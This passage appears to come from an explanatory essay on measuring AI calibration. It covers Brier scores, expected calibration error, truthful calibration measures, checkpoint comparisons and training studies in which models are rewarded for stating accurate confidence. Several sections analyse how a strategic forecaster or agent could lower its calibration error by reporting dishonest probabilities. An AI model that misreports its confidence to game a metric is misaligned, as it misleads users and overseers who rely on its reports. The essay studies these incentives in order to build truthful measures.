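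If the agent instead reports 0.5 for both events, both reports fall into one bin. With probability 0.68, exactly one of the events happens and the bin looks perfectly calibrated. Otherwise, the gap between the reported probability and the observed frequency is 0.5. The expected ECE is therefore 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16, half that of the honest reports.

| Reports | Expected ECE | Expected reliability term | Expected Brier score |
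|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 (honest) | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The reliability term of the Brier score has the same defect as ECE. Reporting 0.5 both times improves that term by 0.08 but worsens the refinement term by 0.17. Only the complete Brier score ranks the honest reports first.

More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 100 events of each kind, the expected ECE is about 0.032 for the honest reports and about 0.023 for saying 0.5 every time. An agent can also get a lower ECE by reporting dishonestly even if its reports aren't calibrated. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* considers events with many different probabilities between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster who never repeats a number gets an ECE of at least one third, while a forecaster who always says slightly more than 50% gets a lower ECE despite being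 slightly miscalibrated.

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual remedy, sorting predictions into wider bins, is only a partial one. If the true probabilities are spread evenly over m bins, an honest forecaster's error from chance is roughly √m times that of a forecaster who always says 50%. With ten bins, the honest forecaster looks about three times worse.

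Lu and colleagues also examined image classifiers saved at different points of training. The standard calibration error showed opposite trends between calibration and predictive quality when computed with 2,000 bins and with 5. Someone comparing an early and a late version of a model with that error could therefore reverse the conclusion by changing the number of bins. The trends were much more stable under the truthful errors they constructed.

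### Can a calibration measure be truthful?

Haghtalab and colleagues classified the existing measures by truthfulness and two other properties. A measure is complete if the penalty per prediction shrinks to zero when the forecasts are correct, and sound if it does not shrink when they are systematically wrong. In the table, T is the number of predictions, and each penalty is the total over all T predictions.

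| Measure | Complete | Sound | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Yes | Yes | No: an honest forecaster's penalty can grow like T while a strategic one pays nothing |
| Smooth calibration error, distance from calibration | Yes | Yes | No: like √T against nothing |
| U-calibration error | Yes | Yes | No: like √T against a constant |
| Brier score and other proper scores | No | Yes | Yes, exactly |
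| Subsampled smooth calibration error | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to a constant factor |

The smooth calibration error replaces bins with weights that change gradually with the stated probability. U-calibration measures the possible losses of people who act on the forecasts, but *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) also lists it as untruthful. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that for any T independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's smooth calibration error grows like √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of log T.

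The Brier score fails only on completeness, because correct forecasts of fair coin flips score 0.25 however many flips there are.

The last measure in the table, which the researchers devised, averages the smooth calibration error over random selections of the predictions. A strategic forecaster gains by using later reports to balance out earlier bad luck, but this works much less well when the forecaster can't tell which earlier predictions will count.

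*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* goes further and removes the constant factor. Its measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, works as follows:

1. Pick a threshold at random between 0 and 1, and split the predictions into those below it and the rest.
2. In each group, add up the differences between report and outcome, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by T².
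4. Average the result over all possible thresholds.

An ordinary binned error divides each group's squared total by the group's size, which rewards merging groups. The new measure omits this division. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, so an honest forecaster's expected error is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/T² however the predictions are grouped, and a false report can only add to it.

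In the two-event example, saying 0.5 twice has the same expected error as reporting honestly, 0.08, because the two misreports cancel out. The agent neither gains nor loses by misreporting. The tie disappears if the agent must choose its answers before it knows which events will come up. Suppose each of the two events is equally likely to be of the 0.2 kind or the 0.8 kind. Half the time both will be of the same kind and the misreports will not cancel, so always saying 0.5 has an overall expected error of 0.125.

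The proof applies to the "batch" setting, in which the forecaster makes all its predictions before it sees any outcome, and the outcomes are independent. An agent that learns results as it works through a series of tasks is in the sequential setting, for which *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proves that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see for measures that ignore the order of the predictions. Suppose n fair coin flips are followed by n events that are certain to happen. Very rarely, all the coins come up tails. The honest forecaster then looks badly miscalibrated, because it gave a 50% chance of heads n times and heads never came up. A strategic forecaster can keep saying 50% for the certain events, so that exactly half of its 50% forecasts come true. If n is large, any complete and sound measure must give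 the strategic forecaster the better result.

Such histories are very rare, so the gain from dishonesty can be tiny. The same paper constructs measures for which this gain shrinks almost exponentially with the number of predictions. These measures ignore the small amount of miscalibration that chance would produce, and add the Brier score with a small weight to limit how much a forecaster can gain by lying, while the calibration part detects miscalibration.

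### What strict propriety guarantees

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that if an agent believes an event has probability p and cares only about its expected score, reporting p is better for it than reporting any other probability.

The statement assumes that the agent has a definite belief and uses it to choose its report. Training a model on the Brier score instead adjusts the model toward reports that score well against actual outcomes. If a model believes it has a 0.9 probability of completing each of a set of tasks but completes 70% of them, training favors reporting 0.7, whether or not the belief changes.

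"Only its expected score" also rules out agents that care about the spread of their scores, for example because they would accept a slightly worse average to avoid a very bad result. Four further conditions are necessary, and a false prediction can be the better choice when one of them fails:

- **No influence on the outcome.** The proof treats p as fixed while r varies, so neither the report nor anything else the agent does for the sake of its score may change the chance of the event.
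- **No other stake in the report.** The agent gains nothing from what people do or think when they read the number. Otherwise even a small gain could outweigh the 0.01 that a misreport of 0.1 costs.
- **No prize for rank.** The agent wants a low score, and does not care whether it is lower than anyone else's.
- **Certain scoring.** The prediction will be resolved and counted, whatever the agent reports and whatever happens.

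## How should an early and a late score be compared?

Developers who train an agent to make better predictions often compare the Brier scores of two checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its training. The score depends on how often the predicted events happen and how predictable they are, as well as on how accurately the agent reports their chances. A fall from 0.25 at the early checkpoint to 0.17 at the late one is therefore not enough to show that the agent has learned to report chances more accurately, because the score can fall that far even if the agent reports exactly as it did before.

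### Four reasons for a falling score

An agent that assigns a probability of either 90% or 10% to events that happen half the time, and is right 70% of the time, has a Brier score of 0.25.

Its calibration could improve. Correcting its reports to 70% and 30% lowers its score to 0.21.

The agent could get better at discrimination. If it keeps saying 90% and 10% but is now right 80% of the time, its score falls to 0.17. The resolution term rises from 0.04 to 0.09, and the reliability term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the forecasts are now closer to the observed frequencies.

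The base rate could change between the early and late scores. It often does when an agent predicts its own success, because training usually makes it succeed more. This changes both the uncertainty term and the gap between the agent's predictions and the outcomes.

Finally, the late checkpoint could have had different questions. An easier set can improve the score without any change in the agent.

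### An agent that always says 95%

Suppose an agent says 95% before every task. The early checkpoint completes 40% of its tasks and the late checkpoint completes 80%.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 95% | 95% |
| Success rate | 40% | 80% |
| Uncertainty term | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Reliability term | 0.3025 | 0.0225 |
| Resolution term | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.5425 | 0.1825 |
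| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score falls by 0.36, or about two thirds, although the agent's reporting never changed. Most of the fall, 0.28, is in the reliability term, so a developer who looked only at that term would conclude that calibration had improved greatly. In a sense it has, since a user who takes the 95% at face value is now misled much less, but the improvement comes entirely from the change in outcomes.

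Predicting the base rate for every task would have scored 0.24 early and 0.16 late, so the agent did worse than that both times. Its AUROC stayed at 0.5 because it never distinguished the tasks it would complete from those it would fail.

A forecaster's Brier score can also get worse while its calibration stays perfect. A forecaster that predicts 10% for events that happen 10% of the time scores 0.09. If the base rate of its questions rises to 50% and it predicts 50%, it scores 0.25. An agent whose success rate rises from 10% to 50%, and which reports that rate correctly throughout, therefore gets a worse score even though it succeeds more often.

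A change in the base rate can easily affect the score more than a change in reporting does. Hoessly calculates that if the true probability of an event rises from 0.1 to 0.2, a perfect forecaster's expected score worsens by 0.07. Misjudging a probability by 0.1 worsens it by only 0.01. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) also warns that the score is sensitive to the base rate, and adds that predictions about rare events affect the score so little that a naive system can get the better score.

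### Why the questions have to match

Two sets of questions can have the same base rate and still differ in difficulty. In two of Hoessly's simulations, the base rate was 50%. In one, the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a predictor that missed them by up to 0.2 had a median score of 0.179. In the other, the true probabilities were closer to 50%, and a predictor that gave each one exactly had a median score of 0.200.

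Human forecasters' scores can also change because their questions become harder or easier. In an online discussion of *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, one commenter compared the first 50 and last 50 predictions of people who had made more than 100. Their Brier scores had not improved, but the commenter noted that these forecasters might have moved on to harder questions. According to a forecast verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research center, weather forecasts may be more accurate because the weather was easier to predict.

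Sometimes a later forecaster cannot be given the same questions as an earlier one, because those questions have since resolved. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems released months or years apart, adjusts scores for question difficulty instead. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the benchmark estimates how hard each question was, then reduces the penalty for doing badly on hard questions and the credit for doing well on easy ones. For questions from prediction markets, it measures difficulty by the market's own Brier score. For the others, it uses a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's ability together.

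The adjustment works best when forecasters share many questions. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared none with the superforecasters, who made their predictions in July 2024, so the comparison between them relies entirely on other models that shared questions with each. A developer who still has both checkpoints can avoid the need for an adjustment by running them on the same questions.

### A procedure for comparing checkpoints

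1. Choose the questions in advance, and give both checkpoints the same prompt, tools and information.
2. Run both checkpoints on every question.
3. For each checkpoint, report the Brier score, its three terms, the AUROC, the average stated probability, and the score of a constant forecast at the base rate.
4. Subtract the early checkpoint's penalty from the late one's on each question, and average the differences.
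5. Calculate an interval for that average by resampling whole tasks.

The early and late checkpoints should have the same information, because a model can score well by copying a forecast it is shown. On ForecastBench's market questions, some models see the current market forecast in their prompt. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts. If only the late checkpoint saw market forecasts, its score would improve for reasons unrelated to training.

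The third step requires several numbers because any one of them can mislead. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models experimental results from biology and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Claude Opus 5 had an AUROC of 0.75 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.74, so both could tell true hypotheses from false ones fairly well. But they were so underconfident that their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A reader who saw only the Brier scores could have missed this ability, and the AUROC doesn't measure calibration. Half of the benchmark's hypotheses are true whatever the model does, so the base rate doesn't move.

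Scoring both checkpoints on the same questions and taking the difference on each question removes much of the luck from the comparison. In Hoessly's simulations with 300 questions and evenly spread probabilities, a perfect forecaster's score lay between 0.144 and 0.190 in 95% of runs. Two equally good checkpoints that answered separate sets of this size could therefore easily differ by 0.03. If they answer the same questions about outside events, a surprising outcome worsens both scores, and much of its effect cancels out in the difference. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and one checkpoint always says 0.7 while the other always says 0.8. Separate sets of questions would each have to be 13 times as large as a shared set to measure the difference between their scores equally precisely.

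The last step uses the bootstrap. The analyst draws tasks at random from the list, allowing repeats, until the sample is as long as the list, and then recalculates the average difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Resampling should draw whole tasks rather than single predictions, because all the predictions within a task share one outcome. An agent that states its chance of success at each of 30 steps in 100 tasks makes 3,000 predictions, but there are only 100 outcomes. If the penalties within each task were identical, an interval based on single predictions would be about 5.5 times too narrow, and chance differences would often look real.

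In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) computed confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks for agents acting in a live environment, and compared checkpoints only on tasks that both had attempted. For agents tested on recorded attempts, Hathidara resampled steps instead, and warns that the resulting intervals understate the uncertainty.

### When the outcomes change as well

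If the agent predicts its own success, the base rate can change even when the tasks stay the same, because the late checkpoint may complete more of them. The agent that always says 95% could therefore show a large paired improvement even when the whole procedure is followed. Its average stated probability would be 95% both times, which would hint that its predictions hadn't improved.

A more direct check scores the early checkpoint's reports against the late checkpoint's outcomes. For this agent the result is 0.1825, the same as the late checkpoint's own score, so none of the fall in the score came from a change in reporting. If the late reports had scored better than the early ones on the late outcomes, the difference would have measured the improvement due to the new reports.

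Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, ran a similar check on Olmo 3 and Marin, open models whose developers publish checkpoints. They reused an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers to trivia questions for later checkpoints, without looking at the later answers. The reused confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for fresh estimates based on how consistently the later checkpoints gave the same answer. Most of the apparent self-knowledge could therefore have come from knowing which questions are easy, because a model that answers a question correctly at one point in training usually does so later.

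To test whether the reports depend on more than the question, Wang and colleagues built "contrast sets", which contain only questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another answers incorrectly. A report that depends only on the question is the same for both answers, so its AUROC on a contrast set is 0.5. The fresh estimates reached 0.73 to 0.82, which shows that they responded to changes in what the model knew. However, higher confidence in every answer from a later checkpoint was enough on its own to reach 0.63 to 0.78, because later checkpoints are right more often.

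Brier scores on a contrast set need a correction. Suppose two checkpoints each have an independent 80% chance of being right on every question, and say so. On the questions where exactly one of them is right, each is right half the time, so their honest 80% looks overconfident. If the stated probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the corrected probability for the first checkpoint's answer is

p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

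Two reports of 0.8 become 0.5 each, while reports of 0.9 and 0.6 become about 0.86 and 0.14.

Analysts should also measure calibration separately for each checkpoint. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one checkpoint is right 50% of the time, another is right 70% of the time, and both always assign 60% confidence. If the analyst pools the predictions, the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though each checkpoint has an ECE of 0.1.

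### What skill scores can and cannot correct

The skill score, 1 minus the ratio of a Brier score to its reference, is meant to make results comparable across events of different difficulty. If the reference is a constant forecast at the base rate, Murphy's decomposition turns it into

skill = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one no better than the reference has a skill of 0.

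The skill score works well for the calibrated constant forecaster, whose skill stays at 0 while its Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25. For the agent that always says 95%, skill rises from −1.26 to −0.14. Both values are negative, which correctly shows that the agent was worse than the base rate throughout, but the increase still looks like progress in prediction. The skill score adjusts for the uncertainty of the outcomes, but it can rise either because the agent changed its reports to fit the outcomes better or because the outcomes moved closer to what it was already reporting.

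Pooling different kinds of task can also produce a positive skill score when the forecaster has no skill. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands where nobody can forecast the weather, so the best forecast is each island's long-run frequencies. Suppose the temperature is above zero on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other. Stating the local rate scores 0.09 on each island, which is a skill of 0. But if an analyst pools equal numbers of days from both, the base rate is 50%, the reference score is 0.25, and the skill is 0.64. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, although within each island it is 0.5.

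An agent that faces a mixture of easy and hard tasks can improve its score by telling the easy tasks from the hard ones. This is real information, but much less than knowing which of the hard tasks it will complete. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately, or averaging the groups' skill scores if a single number is necessary. They also suggest checking, before trusting any other result, that a forecast with no skill gets a skill score of zero.

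Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, argues against using skill scores at all. A skill of 1 is usually unattainable, because even someone who knows every probability exactly can't foresee the outcomes. Skill scores are also biased in small samples because they involve dividing by a noisy number. When two equally good systems forecast a quantity with normally distributed errors, the expected skill of one relative to the other should be 0, but it is −0.25 with 10 forecasts and −0.02 with 100. A simulation showed that the Brier skill score is biased too. The plain difference between two scores has no such bias, so Wheatcroft prefers to report and bootstrap that difference.

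When two checkpoints predict the same outside events, there is little reason to compare anything other than their raw Brier scores. Both have the same reference score, so converting to skill scores only divides the difference by a constant. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) likewise finds such scaling useful for comparing conditions with different base rates, but not for comparing methods at a fixed base rate. In its smallest samples with rare events, scaling reversed which prediction method looked best, and the paper advises caution about those cases.

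### Early in training, early in a task, or early before the event

So far "early" has meant early in training, but it can also mean near the start of a task or long before an event resolves. In these cases the same unchanged model can make both the early and the late predictions, so a better late score does not necessarily mean that the model has learned anything.

In Hathidara's data, successful attempts account for a smaller share of the predictions at later steps. The agent worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and stated at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task. Before any training on its confidence, its average estimate was about 48%, both for the first three steps and for all steps. Its Brier score was 0.229 for the first three steps and 0.250 for all steps. Failed attempts last longer, so they contribute more of the later predictions. About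 20% of the predictions in the first three steps came from successful attempts, compared with 6% of all predictions. A constant forecast at each of these base rates would have scored about 0.16 for the first three steps and 0.05 for all steps.

The length of attempts also distorts AUROC. Ranking earlier steps above later ones, with no input from the agent, gave an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, better than the agent's own 0.74. Over the first three steps, this ranking was no better than chance. Hathidara therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and the same step, to remove the effects of task difficulty and step position.

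Predictions about outside events usually improve as the event approaches, because more information becomes available. Suppose an agent correctly gives each event in a set a 60% chance a month ahead. By the day before, it has learned enough to give half of them a 90% chance and the other half 30%, again correctly. Its expected Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.15, although it was honest and perfectly calibrated on both dates.

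Differences in forecast timing can bias a comparison between checkpoints. If each checkpoint forecasts as soon as it is ready, the late one forecasts closer to when the same events resolve. Both should forecast on the same date. Even then, the late checkpoint may still have an advantage if its training data include more recent news.

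## What have early and late scores shown in training runs?

In training runs published in 2025 and 2026, Brier scores fell sharply when developers rewarded models for stating accurate probabilities. Most of the fall came from models learning to state probabilities close to their average success rate instead of claiming near certainty. Many also got better at telling their successes from their failures, but this gain was smaller and came partly from recognizing hard questions.

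### Training that rewards only correct answers

A language model first learns to predict text (pre-training). Developers then adjust its behavior (post-training), for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave early evidence that post-training can damage calibration. The pre-trained model's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were right, but the match was much worse after post-training.

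*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a similar loss of calibration in the open model Mistral-7B and linked it to the training objective. Pre-training uses the logarithmic score, which is proper, and so does fine-tuning on example answers. The model was better calibrated after each of these stages than after a further stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and does not use a proper score.

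Both of these results concern probabilities computed from a model's outputs, not confidence that the model states in words. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured stated confidence before and after training. The study used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the relevant ones for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest.

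The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes attempts that earned above-average reward more likely. In the standard version, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whatever confidence the model states. The table compares the untrained model with one trained on this standard reward and one trained with the researchers' method, RLCR ("reinforcement learning with calibration rewards"), which adds a Brier term to the reward.

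| | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| **Average of six other datasets** | | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

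On HotpotQA, training with the correctness reward improved the Brier score from 0.53 to 0.37, but the trained model's stated confidence did not distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. The model was wrong 37% of the time, its Brier score and ECE were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that states 100% every time would get these results. Stating 63% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.23.

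The model's average confidence was higher after this training than before it. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the untrained model's average confidence was at most 93%. The score improved because the model answered more questions correctly, as with the agent that always predicts 95%.

The change in reporting is easier to see on the other six datasets, which include trivia, mathematics and science questions, because accuracy barely changed there and could not hide the effect of the higher confidence. The Brier score on these datasets worsened from 0.41 to 0.46, which is again the error rate. Someone who looked only at HotpotQA would conclude that the training had improved the model's confidence, the opposite of what they would conclude from the other datasets alone.

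The trained model's word probabilities held some information about its mistakes that its stated confidence left out. Damani and colleagues also averaged the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. On HotpotQA, this average had an AUROC of 0.72, the best of any method they tried, but a poor Brier score of 0.36 because the probabilities were too high. On the other datasets, its AUROC was only 0.60. It is also debatable whether such a probability counts as a belief.

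### Adding the Brier score to the reward

If o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the RLCR reward is

R = o − (q − o)²

A correct answer with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model stated 90% confidence and −0.01 if it stated 10%.

One worry about this reward is that a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0%. Damani and colleagues prove that the correctness term removes this incentive. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is

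p − p(1 − p) = p²

An answer with a 60% chance therefore earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance.

The proof fails for some proper scores. With the logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn more. A reward for calibration alone has the same problem, even if it uses the Brier score.

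RLCR reached a Brier score of 0.21 on HotpotQA, with almost the same accuracy as training with the correctness reward. A model that had learned only that it is right 62% of the time, and gave that confidence for every answer, would have scored 0.235. So only about 0.025 of the total improvement from 0.53 to 0.21 required the model to tell which answers were more likely to be right, while the other 0.295 or so did not.

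The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model learned to tell questions apart to some extent. It may have done this partly by noticing when the paragraphs lacked the evidence, which another careful reader could also notice. In fact, a separate classifier did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.66 and a Brier score of 0.22. It started from the same base model and learned to judge the answers of the model trained with the correctness reward.

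RLCR also had a Brier score of 0.21 on the other datasets, but more of it came from miscalibration. ECE there was 0.21, so miscalibration accounts for at least 0.04 of the score. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.03, so miscalibration accounts for at most 0.03.

It is also harder to tell whether 0.21 on these datasets beats the base rate. The average accuracy of 56.2% suggests a reference of 0.246, but this is too lenient because the datasets differ in difficulty, and always reporting each dataset's own accuracy would score below 0.246. The comparison with the untrained model is clearer. The score fell from 0.41 to 0.21 while accuracy rose by only three percentage points, so most of the improvement must have come from the reported probabilities.

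RLCR changes the reward used in standard training and also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Damani and colleagues tested these changes separately. Without the written analysis, the RLCR model scored 0.23 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere. The model trained with the correctness reward scored 0.35 and 0.41 when prompted to write such an analysis. Writing the analysis improved both models' scores, but changing the reward had a much larger effect.

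In a second set of runs, the researchers trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR improved the Brier score on mathematics from 0.40 to 0.17, and a version that first learned from 500 written analyses of uncertainty reached 0.14. That version's predictions about its own answers also improved on other subjects, where it had the best Brier score, 0.24, but its accuracy there fell from 47.8% before training to 43.8%.

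The researchers also checked whether the model's confidence was consistent. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one of the answers can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. The total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets. The model with the correctness reward did worse.

### Why calibration improves more easily than discrimination

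A model can get much of a calibration reward by lowering all its stated probabilities together. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found this pattern when they trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with RLCR and two similar methods. During training, ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14 and the Brier score improved, but AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

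They trace the problem to the confidence levels that models state before training. They sampled ten answers per question from three open models, and the models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers. Even for wrong answers, the models mostly used a few high values, so early in training the model rarely tried a low one.

Reinforcement learning of this kind can only reward what the model writes. The effect on rarely used numbers can be worked out exactly. A model gives each possible confidence value an internal score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes that value more likely. Suppose the model writes value i with probability πᵢ, that value earns an expected reward of uᵢ, and the average reward over all the values is J. Then the gradient, meaning how strongly training pushes the logit up or down, is

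πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

A value can be much better than average and still get almost no push if πᵢ is tiny.

For example, suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes either 95% or 40%. The expected Brier penalties are about 0.54 and 0.24, so 40% is better. If the model writes 40% half the time, the push toward it is 0.076. If it writes 40% only once in a hundred attempts, the push is 0.003, about 25 times weaker. These experiments use eight attempts per question, so at that rate there is only an 8% chance that the model writes 40% in any of them.

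The model can much more easily move from one common number to another, for instance from 95% to 80%. That reduces overconfidence on average, but it doesn't require the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After RLCR training, the model's accuracy was 39 points lower on the hard problems in MinervaMath than on the easier ones in MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

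Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the need to sample numbers. Their method reads off the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each confidence level from 0 to 100 and computes the expected Brier penalty directly:

Σ qᵢ(o − i/100)²

This penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence level closest to its real chance of being right. Because the calculation covers every level, the model can learn a good one without happening to sample it, although a level with a tiny probability still gets a tiny gradient. Results depended heavily on the model. After training on HotpotQA, ECE on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a version of Llama, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B.

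The remedy that Wang, Luo and colleagues propose, CalibSFT, changes which numbers the model uses before reinforcement learning begins. It has three steps:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own outcome (1 or 0). If 60% of the answers to a question are correct, the target is 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.3 for a wrong one.
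2. The researchers choose an equal number of examples for each target value, so the model practices low and middling numbers as often as high ones.
3. The model learns to produce these targets. It learns the reasoning and the answer only from correct examples, so it can learn to doubt its mistakes without learning to repeat them.

The targets for a question still average to its success rate. In the example, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The proper score therefore still favors that rate for the question as a whole, and the gap between 0.8 and 0.3 encourages the model to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

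Reinforcement learning then used the same reward as before, but the model tried about twice as many different numbers per question. The table shows the finished models' average results.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | General reasoning: accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 45% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Correctness reward | 64% | 0.73 | 0.31 | 44% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
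| RLCR | 65% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT alone | 59% | 0.80 | 0.17 | 46% | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.86 | 0.13 | 46% | 0.71 | 0.23 |

Calibration rewards look better in these final tests than in the training curves. Without CalibSFT, AUROC was still higher than in the untrained model for four of the five reward methods tested, including RLCR, and lower for the fifth. In mathematics, RLCR's Brier score of 0.14 was also better than the model could have achieved by stating its average accuracy on each benchmark, which would have scored about 0.20 before training and 0.19 after. Calibration rewards can therefore improve discrimination, but the training curves show that a falling Brier score does not guarantee it.

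The correctness reward improved the Brier score on the training subject and worsened it on others, as in the experiments by Damani and colleagues.

CalibSFT alone can overcorrect. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model got 95% right after CalibSFT, but its ECE was 0.31 and its Brier score was 0.26. Always stating 95% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.05. The model's practice examples covered the whole range of confidence levels equally, which presumably made it too ready to state low ones. RLCR then brought the ECE down to 0.03. For all five methods, starting from CalibSFT improved the average Brier score, ECE and AUROC on both groups of benchmarks.

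### An agent that predicts its own success

An agent working through a task with many steps has to predict whether the whole attempt will succeed, often long before the outcome is clear. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to make these predictions in ALFWorld, a household simulation. After each attempt, Hathidara used the Brier score to compare the model's confidence at every step with the final outcome.

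The agent made six attempts at each task. Training rewarded an attempt for doing better than the other five, and a stated probability for scoring better than the group's average. The calibration reward had four versions, each with a small extra term to keep the stated probabilities spread out, so no run used the Brier score alone. A fifth agent was rewarded for succeeding and for writing its confidence in the right format, but not for calibration. Each version had only one training run, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

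The agents trained with a calibration reward completed 19% to 20% of their attempts, about the same as the untrained agent. This makes their scores easier to interpret than the HotpotQA scores, because a change in the success rate can't explain much of the improvement.

Over all steps, the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Stating the base rate of 5% or 6% at every step would also have scored between 0.044 and 0.054. The agents' average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Hathidara notes that much of the drop in the Brier score therefore reflects the agents learning the base rate.

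The first three steps are a fairer test, because long failed attempts do not yet dominate the predictions. On those steps, the score fell from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157, while always predicting the base rate would have scored between 0.151 and 0.162. At best, the trained agents did slightly better than this constant forecast.

AUROC shows that the agents learned something beyond the base rate. Among these early predictions, it rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the agent without a calibration reward. Hathidara then looked for the cause of the increase by restricting which predictions were compared.

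| AUROC in the first three steps | Untrained | With calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| All successful attempts against all failed ones | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Using only each task's average confidence | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Successful against failed attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The agents got better at ranking tasks by difficulty, though the gain in the second row was statistically clear for only one of the four versions. They did not detectably improve at recognizing which attempts at the same task would fail, the test Hathidara had chosen in advance. But only 15 to 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

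The trained agent also recognized hard tasks earlier. At the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a small test with random sampling turned off, the untrained agent had stated exactly 50% at that step on all 64 tasks. The training method probably explains the change. When all six attempts at a task fail, training pushes down every confidence statement about that task, including those at the first step. The agent can then learn that this kind of task is hard, but it can't learn from six failures how a good attempt differs from a bad one.

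A run in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, was a partial exception. On tasks where both the untrained and the trained agent had mixed results, the trained agent better distinguished its good attempts from its bad ones in the first three steps. Its AUROC was 0.07 higher, but this gain disappeared over the whole game. Across all the tasks with mixed results, the trained agent's early AUROC was 0.51, roughly chance. Hathidara could not establish whether the calibration reward or more reliable formatting had caused the gain.

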